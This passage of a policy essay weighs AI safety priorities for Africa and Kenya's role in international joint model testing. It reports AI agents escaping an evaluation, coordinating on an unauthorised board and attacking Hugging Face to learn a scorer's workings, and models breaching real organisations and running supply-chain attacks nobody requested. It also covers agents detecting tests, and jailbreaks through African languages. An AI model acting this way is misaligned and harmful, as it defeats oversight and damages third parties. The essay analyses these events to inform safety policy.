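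African officials who discuss AI's dangers at all mostly discuss present harms, which is evidence against the claim that concern about extinction has pushed those harms off governments' agendas. Iluobe and Selvan regard the neglect of structural risks as a mistake. They thank attendees at an effective altruism conference for inspiring further thoughts on the topic, which suggests that they are not hostile to the Northern safety agenda.

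It is harder to tell from their ratings whether enthusiasm for development draws attention from present harms. Every strategy scored high on development, so that score cannot explain why safety gets so much more attention in Morocco's strategy than in Senegal's. Tone does vary, and the more enthusiastic strategies tend to cover safety less.

| Tone of the strategy | Number of strategies | Number rated low on safety |
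|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 4 | 3 |
| Instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) | 8 | 3 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 |

The pattern fits Iluobe and Selvan's argument, but 14 documents is a very small sample. A strategy that discusses risks at length will also tend to sound cautious, so the two ratings partly measure the same thing. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether independent readers would have given the same ratings. They left out some speeches because of language and translation problems, and most African countries have no AI strategy to rate.

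Iluobe and Selvan consider other explanations for what governments write. One is that safety is a luxury for governments short of money, but they reply that disinformation and surveillance are already hurting people. They also suggest that large technology companies influence which problems officials treat as urgent. They think present harms get more attention than structural ones because present harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws.

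Much more money is available for using AI than for studying its dangers. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million for African clinics, about 67 times what ILINA and AI Safety South Africa are known to have received or been promised. The clinics project may save lives, and this comparison doesn't show that it took money from anyone. But a health ministry that has just accepted such a project may be reluctant to publicise the project's failures.

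Official documents are also weak evidence of what governments do. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism, job losses and the power of technology platforms as problems the state should address. Yet Joan Kinyua says Kenyan data workers still cannot hold foreign companies to account. A government can recognise a harm but lack the inspectors, courts or will to stop it, so neither fear of extinction nor enthusiasm for growth need be the cause.

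## Whether frontier risks reach Africa and whether African researchers can affect them

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, doubts that the most extreme AI scenarios have much to do with Africa. At the roundtable in February 2026, he scoffed at the idea of an AI "pressing a nuclear button in Africa". He put the chance of such events at "nil" but wanted a few scientists to keep studying them, according to Digital Watch. Five months later, AI agents that had escaped from a test attacked a company whose services many African researchers use.

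### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

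Ireri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, and a control evaluation checks whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get round them. The July incident bears on all three, because the agents could break into a real company, they did so in pursuit of a test result, and the barriers around them failed. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test.

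In this case, the victim reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI was exaggerating the dangers of its products to seem important, as critics in 2023 suspected AI companies of doing.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

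In September Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software the victim relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assignment. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

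Calling these dangers conjecture is no longer reasonable. A model that can attack a company by accident could probably also do it for a criminal who got past its safeguards, so the findings are relevant to misuse as well as loss of control. They are much less informative about extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system would need a goal that led it to do so, and it would have to keep running after people discovered it, obtain money and computers, and find a way to kill people on every continent. None of the incidents is evidence of those steps.

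### The trial with biology novices

Biological weapons matter more than cyberattacks to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, because a pathogen can spread by itself. It would also reach Africans who have never gone online. But the evidence that AI helps people make such weapons is weaker than the evidence that it helps them hack.

In the most direct test so far, a randomised trial, novices attempted laboratory work in biology. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those without. The trial is a better guide to the danger from untrained people than Darlington Akogo's computer-based study, because much of the difficulty of making a pathogen is in the physical work.

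The models may still have helped, even though the result was "not significantly better". Suppose five of 75 novices succeed without AI and eight of 75 succeed with it. That is 60% more successes, but it isn't statistically significant because chance could easily produce a difference of three people. The trial's models are also more than a year old, and no similar trial of 2026 models is known.

A trial with novices can't show how much AI helps experts. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders would need unusual access to check the assessment.

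### From a software update to a payment failure

Cyberattacks are the frontier risk that most clearly reaches Africa, because so much of the continent's software and computing comes from abroad. Many African language projects, including some of Masakhane's, share their models and datasets on Hugging Face. There is no known evidence that the July intrusion damaged any of them. But if the agents had altered a Hausa speech dataset, every team that later trained on it could have ended up with a faulty model.

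Cloud services create a similar dependence. Segun and colleagues report that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, that Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa, and that Microsoft is expanding with G42, an Emirati company. The researchers worry mostly about sovereignty, but the same arrangements determine who goes offline when an attack succeeds.

Suppose a payment company in an African capital runs its service on a foreign cloud and uses a free software library that thousands of other companies use. An attacker with a frontier model, or an AI agent acting outside its test environment, hides malicious code in an update to the library. The payment company's computers install the update overnight, and the code steals the administrators' passwords and locks them out. By morning, shopkeepers can't take payments, wages don't arrive, and a clinic can't pay for generator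 fuel, even though nobody chose the country as a target.

Segun and colleagues note that Africa has computer incident response teams. Such a team could warn the public and help the payment company, but it couldn't repair a server in Dublin or make the cloud provider restore its country's service first. People without internet access would suffer too, since many use mobile money on basic phones.

The damage from a payment failure would depend on how long it lasted. In a country with a GDP of $40 billion, output averages about $110 million a day. If the failure stopped a third of that output, the loss would take 55 days to reach $2 billion, the 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues count as severe. Most payment failures would end long before that. To meet the threshold, an attack would probably have to hit several services that depend on each other, such as payments, electricity and hospitals,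 or kill people by interrupting their care.

Criminals attacked payment systems before frontier models existed. The new danger is that more people could do it, or that an agent could do it without anyone intending it. Moving the service to a local data centre might not help, because a large foreign company can probably afford better security than a small local one. Speakers at the February roundtable suggested a simpler approach of using more than one supplier and keeping a method that works without computers.

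### African responses since July

African machine learning researchers have published no known response to the Hugging Face intrusion. This is weak evidence of indifference, because only three months have passed and researchers may have discussed it at meetings or on social media.

Orembo published her article on 28 July, 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. She did not mention the attack, and wrote of systems that might "eventually" operate beyond meaningful human control. Her case for studying deployment risks doesn't depend on the timing, and the attack fits her account of risk fairly well, because the danger came from the arrangements around the agents as well as from their abilities.

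In September, policymakers and academics met at Daystar University in Kenya to hear the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kimaiyo (2026) says in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that they discussed AI's growing capabilities and how to manage its risks. So Kenyan universities and officials are at least following the subject.

Before July, Jonathan Shock had already connected more capable AI with election disinformation, the harm that worries him most. He told the February roundtable that one malicious person could now build an agent to run a disinformation campaign, and that he rarely heard policy people discuss this danger. For Shock, then, more capable AI makes a present harm worse, so he doesn't have to choose between worrying about advanced AI and worrying about present harms.

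### Proposals for an African safety institute

In May 2025, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) called on the new Africa AI Council to set up, in two stages, a regional body to help reduce frontier risks. A temporary working group of existing experts would agree on a regional position and represent the Council abroad. A permanent task force would then check whether AI models in use met African safety standards and study how AI risks might appear in particular countries. Once countries had their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for them to share what they had learned.

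The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the proposal. Its three authors take the Northern agenda more seriously than many African policy papers do and warn that advanced AI could cause mass devastation "or even human extinction". They prefer a regional body because building national AI governance can take two years or more, which they consider too slow. They suggest using the work of existing groups, including the ILINA Program, where Abungu works.

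Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa made five demands at the webinar in September 2025, according to the organization. He wanted an African AI safety institute that works across borders, and transparency about the technology and the decisions behind it. He also wanted AI built with varied African data, attention to its effects on jobs and economic dependence, and coordination across the continent. The institute and the coordination would help most with frontier risks. The other three would be useful even if frontier AI stopped improving.

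Orembo wants a regional institute that works through the African Union. She argues that few of Africa's 54 countries could run a sophisticated testing body alone, but that they could pool their experts. She would also include civil society groups, because people often report harm to them before officials hear of it.

The choice of host could determine what a task force can say. The Africa AI Council grew out of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries that promotes digital growth, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. If the Council hosted it, the task force might hesitate to criticise a product that the Council's members had just bought. The African Union represents more countries and has a wider purpose, but it would probably move more slowly. Machine learning researchers would have some influence in the Council, since Vukosi Marivate is a member.

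None of these bodies could stop a company in California from releasing a model, but they could advise governments not to buy it. At the roundtable, Thigo suggested guidelines to help governments negotiate, and the panel discussed making safety benchmarks and audits a condition of public contracts. Companies want African customers, so if 20 governments asked for the same test, developers would have a good reason to pass it. But African governments also compete for data centres and investment, and Thigo told them to "stop competing".

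Orembo was still arguing for a regional institute in July 2026, more than a year after the Brookings proposal. The African Hub in Cape Town may be the closest to one. At its launch, Emily Middleton, a British official, hoped it would become a "centre of gravity" for African-led research, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. But the Hub is a research project and has no power to inspect products or set conditions for their sale.

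### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya already works with the Northern safety institutes, having joined their international network at its first meeting in San Francisco in 2024. Thigo said then that the network would help to avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote six months later that Africa was excluded from the network, which was true of every African country except Kenya.

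After a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

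Kenya can belong to the network without having a testing institute like Britain's. The network's reports credit some of the work to "Kenya AISI", but they describe the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The Kenyan team is small, and two of the four Kenyans named in the reports, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also worked on Ireri and colleagues' paper.

The network agrees on ways to test models but has no authority over their release. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance could help African groups that want companies and governments to trust their results.

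### Joint tests in Kiswahili

Kenya has taken part in two of the network's joint tests. For the first, which Vij and colleagues describe, members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm, including privacy, violent crime and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Singapore's institute ran two open models in ten languages, and speakers of each language judged the models' answers.

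Across all the languages, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks.

The Kenyan team also recorded how the models failed. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Others began to explain something illegal before noting that it was illegal, or replied in English. An AI judge marked an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal, a mistake that only someone who reads Kiswahili could have caught.

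Safeguards also did badly against jailbreaks in Japanese and Korean, so the weaknesses were not specific to African languages. The members ran most of the tests only once, few people checked the answers, and neither model was at the frontier. The results show that safeguards can weaken in Kiswahili, but not how much they weaken in the models that worry AISI.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the second test, which examined how two models acting as agents handled fraud and sensitive information in nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks, all ten about fraud. The models did much worse than in the first test.

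| | Test of chat answers | Test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average safe result, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Average safe result, other model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Above 5% in six of ten languages, not including Kiswahili | 15% to 41%, with Kiswahili among the highest |

The two tests used different models and tasks, so the columns are only roughly comparable. An agent could also fail the second test without doing any harm, for example by refusing a harmless request. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Even so, the last row gives the network a practical reason to want more Kenyan testers, because AI judges agreed fairly well with people about Kiswahili chat but had much more trouble with the long records of agents' actions.

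Local knowledge could also make tests of the most capable models more realistic. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation, and a few carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in the real world. An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks. A Kenyan researcher who knows how local mobile-money fraudsters write could produce a more convincing scam for such a test than an evaluator in London could.

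Kenya had a smaller part in the cybersecurity tests. It helped to analyse the results, while Britain, Australia and the European Union ran the models. This gave Kenyan researchers some experience with the kind of danger that appeared in July, but little control over what the network tested.

### Languages as a way past safeguards

African languages matter to frontier safety even for people with no particular interest in Africa. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. An attacker in any country can exploit such a weakness without speaking Zulu, by using a translation program. An African tester who finds the weakness may therefore protect people outside Africa as well as within it.

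This is probably the best argument that African researchers can influence frontier risks. It applies more to misuse than to loss of control, since nobody had to trick the July agents in a poorly tested language. It will also weaken as companies improve their safeguards in more languages. On the AfriGuard test, the best commercial models already do nearly as well in African languages as in English.

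Evidence from clinics and other places where people use AI may last longer. For example, a tester might find that an agent mixes up two nurses' orders because the nurses share a login. Engineers at an AI company could simulate this if they thought of it.

### African seats on scientific panels

Researchers can also influence the reports that governments read. Representatives from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Marivate sits on the United Nations' scientific panel. Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI policy at the UN, told the roundtable that African representation on that panel had exceeded expectations. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) credits Kenya with helping to establish the panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

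The panel's preliminary report has already presented the medical translation errors to governments. Panel members can draw attention to such evidence, but someone has to collect it first. Okolo said that when she searched databases of AI incidents for "Africa", she got results about African Americans. She knew of disputes over automatic exam grading at universities in Nigeria and South Africa mainly because she follows such news closely. An African incident database would give panel members more evidence to cite and would cost far less than a laboratory.

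### Compute, access and money

Limited computing power restricts some kinds of safety research more than others. A researcher only has to pay for each query to test a commercial model's answers, but she needs expensive processors to study how a large model works inside or to retrain it. The African Compute Initiative should help with research that needs these processors.

France's evaluation institute has published advice that suits small teams. According to AISI's summary, it recommends identifying which decision a test should inform and starting with a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. A group in Kampala could send a model 50 dangerous requests in Luganda in an afternoon. If the model refused all 50, the group could move on to another language. If it answered ten, the group would have good reason to ask a funder for a larger study.

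Access to models is harder to solve. AISI could test Astra before release and with OpenAI's filters off. A researcher in Dakar who has only the public product can't repeat that test, and won't know whether a refusal means the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked it. Thigo said at the roundtable that African scientists need access to models for safety research, and argued that African countries are among the biggest users of systems like ChatGPT. Companies may listen to a large market, but they have not promised African scientists the access that Britain has.

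Foreign money also affects which companies African researchers can examine. International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational corporations. If one of those corporations sells the model they are testing, the researchers have a conflict of interest, or at least others will suspect one. Public money from several African governments would give a regional institute more independence, though the institute would have to be willing to criticise those governments' systems.

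Most of these limits also apply to researchers in Europe and Asia. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion, and METR could investigate it only afterwards. An African institute would have little influence on how laboratories contain their agents. It could do more to address misuse in African languages and to prepare local services for an attack.

### Evidence that would change minds

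Someone who shares Thigo's view should take frontier risks more seriously if an agent kept operating for weeks after its developer tried to stop it, or if an attack by a frontier model shut down an African bank or hospital. They should also do so if novices with 2026 models clearly outperformed novices without them in a new biology trial, especially if the novices with models completed the hardest steps.

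People who worry about catastrophe should worry less if the same trial found no benefit and independent testers repeatedly failed to make agents break out of properly isolated systems. They could worry less about Africa in particular if studies of past payment and cloud failures showed that local services usually recover within hours and that people have other ways to pay.

It is easier to test whether African researchers can influence frontier risks. Kenya or the Hub could report a serious weakness to a frontier company and publish how the company responded. If the company delayed a release or repaired its safeguards, that would be good evidence of influence. If several reports changed nothing, African governments would do better to spend the money on backup systems and on people who can repair them.
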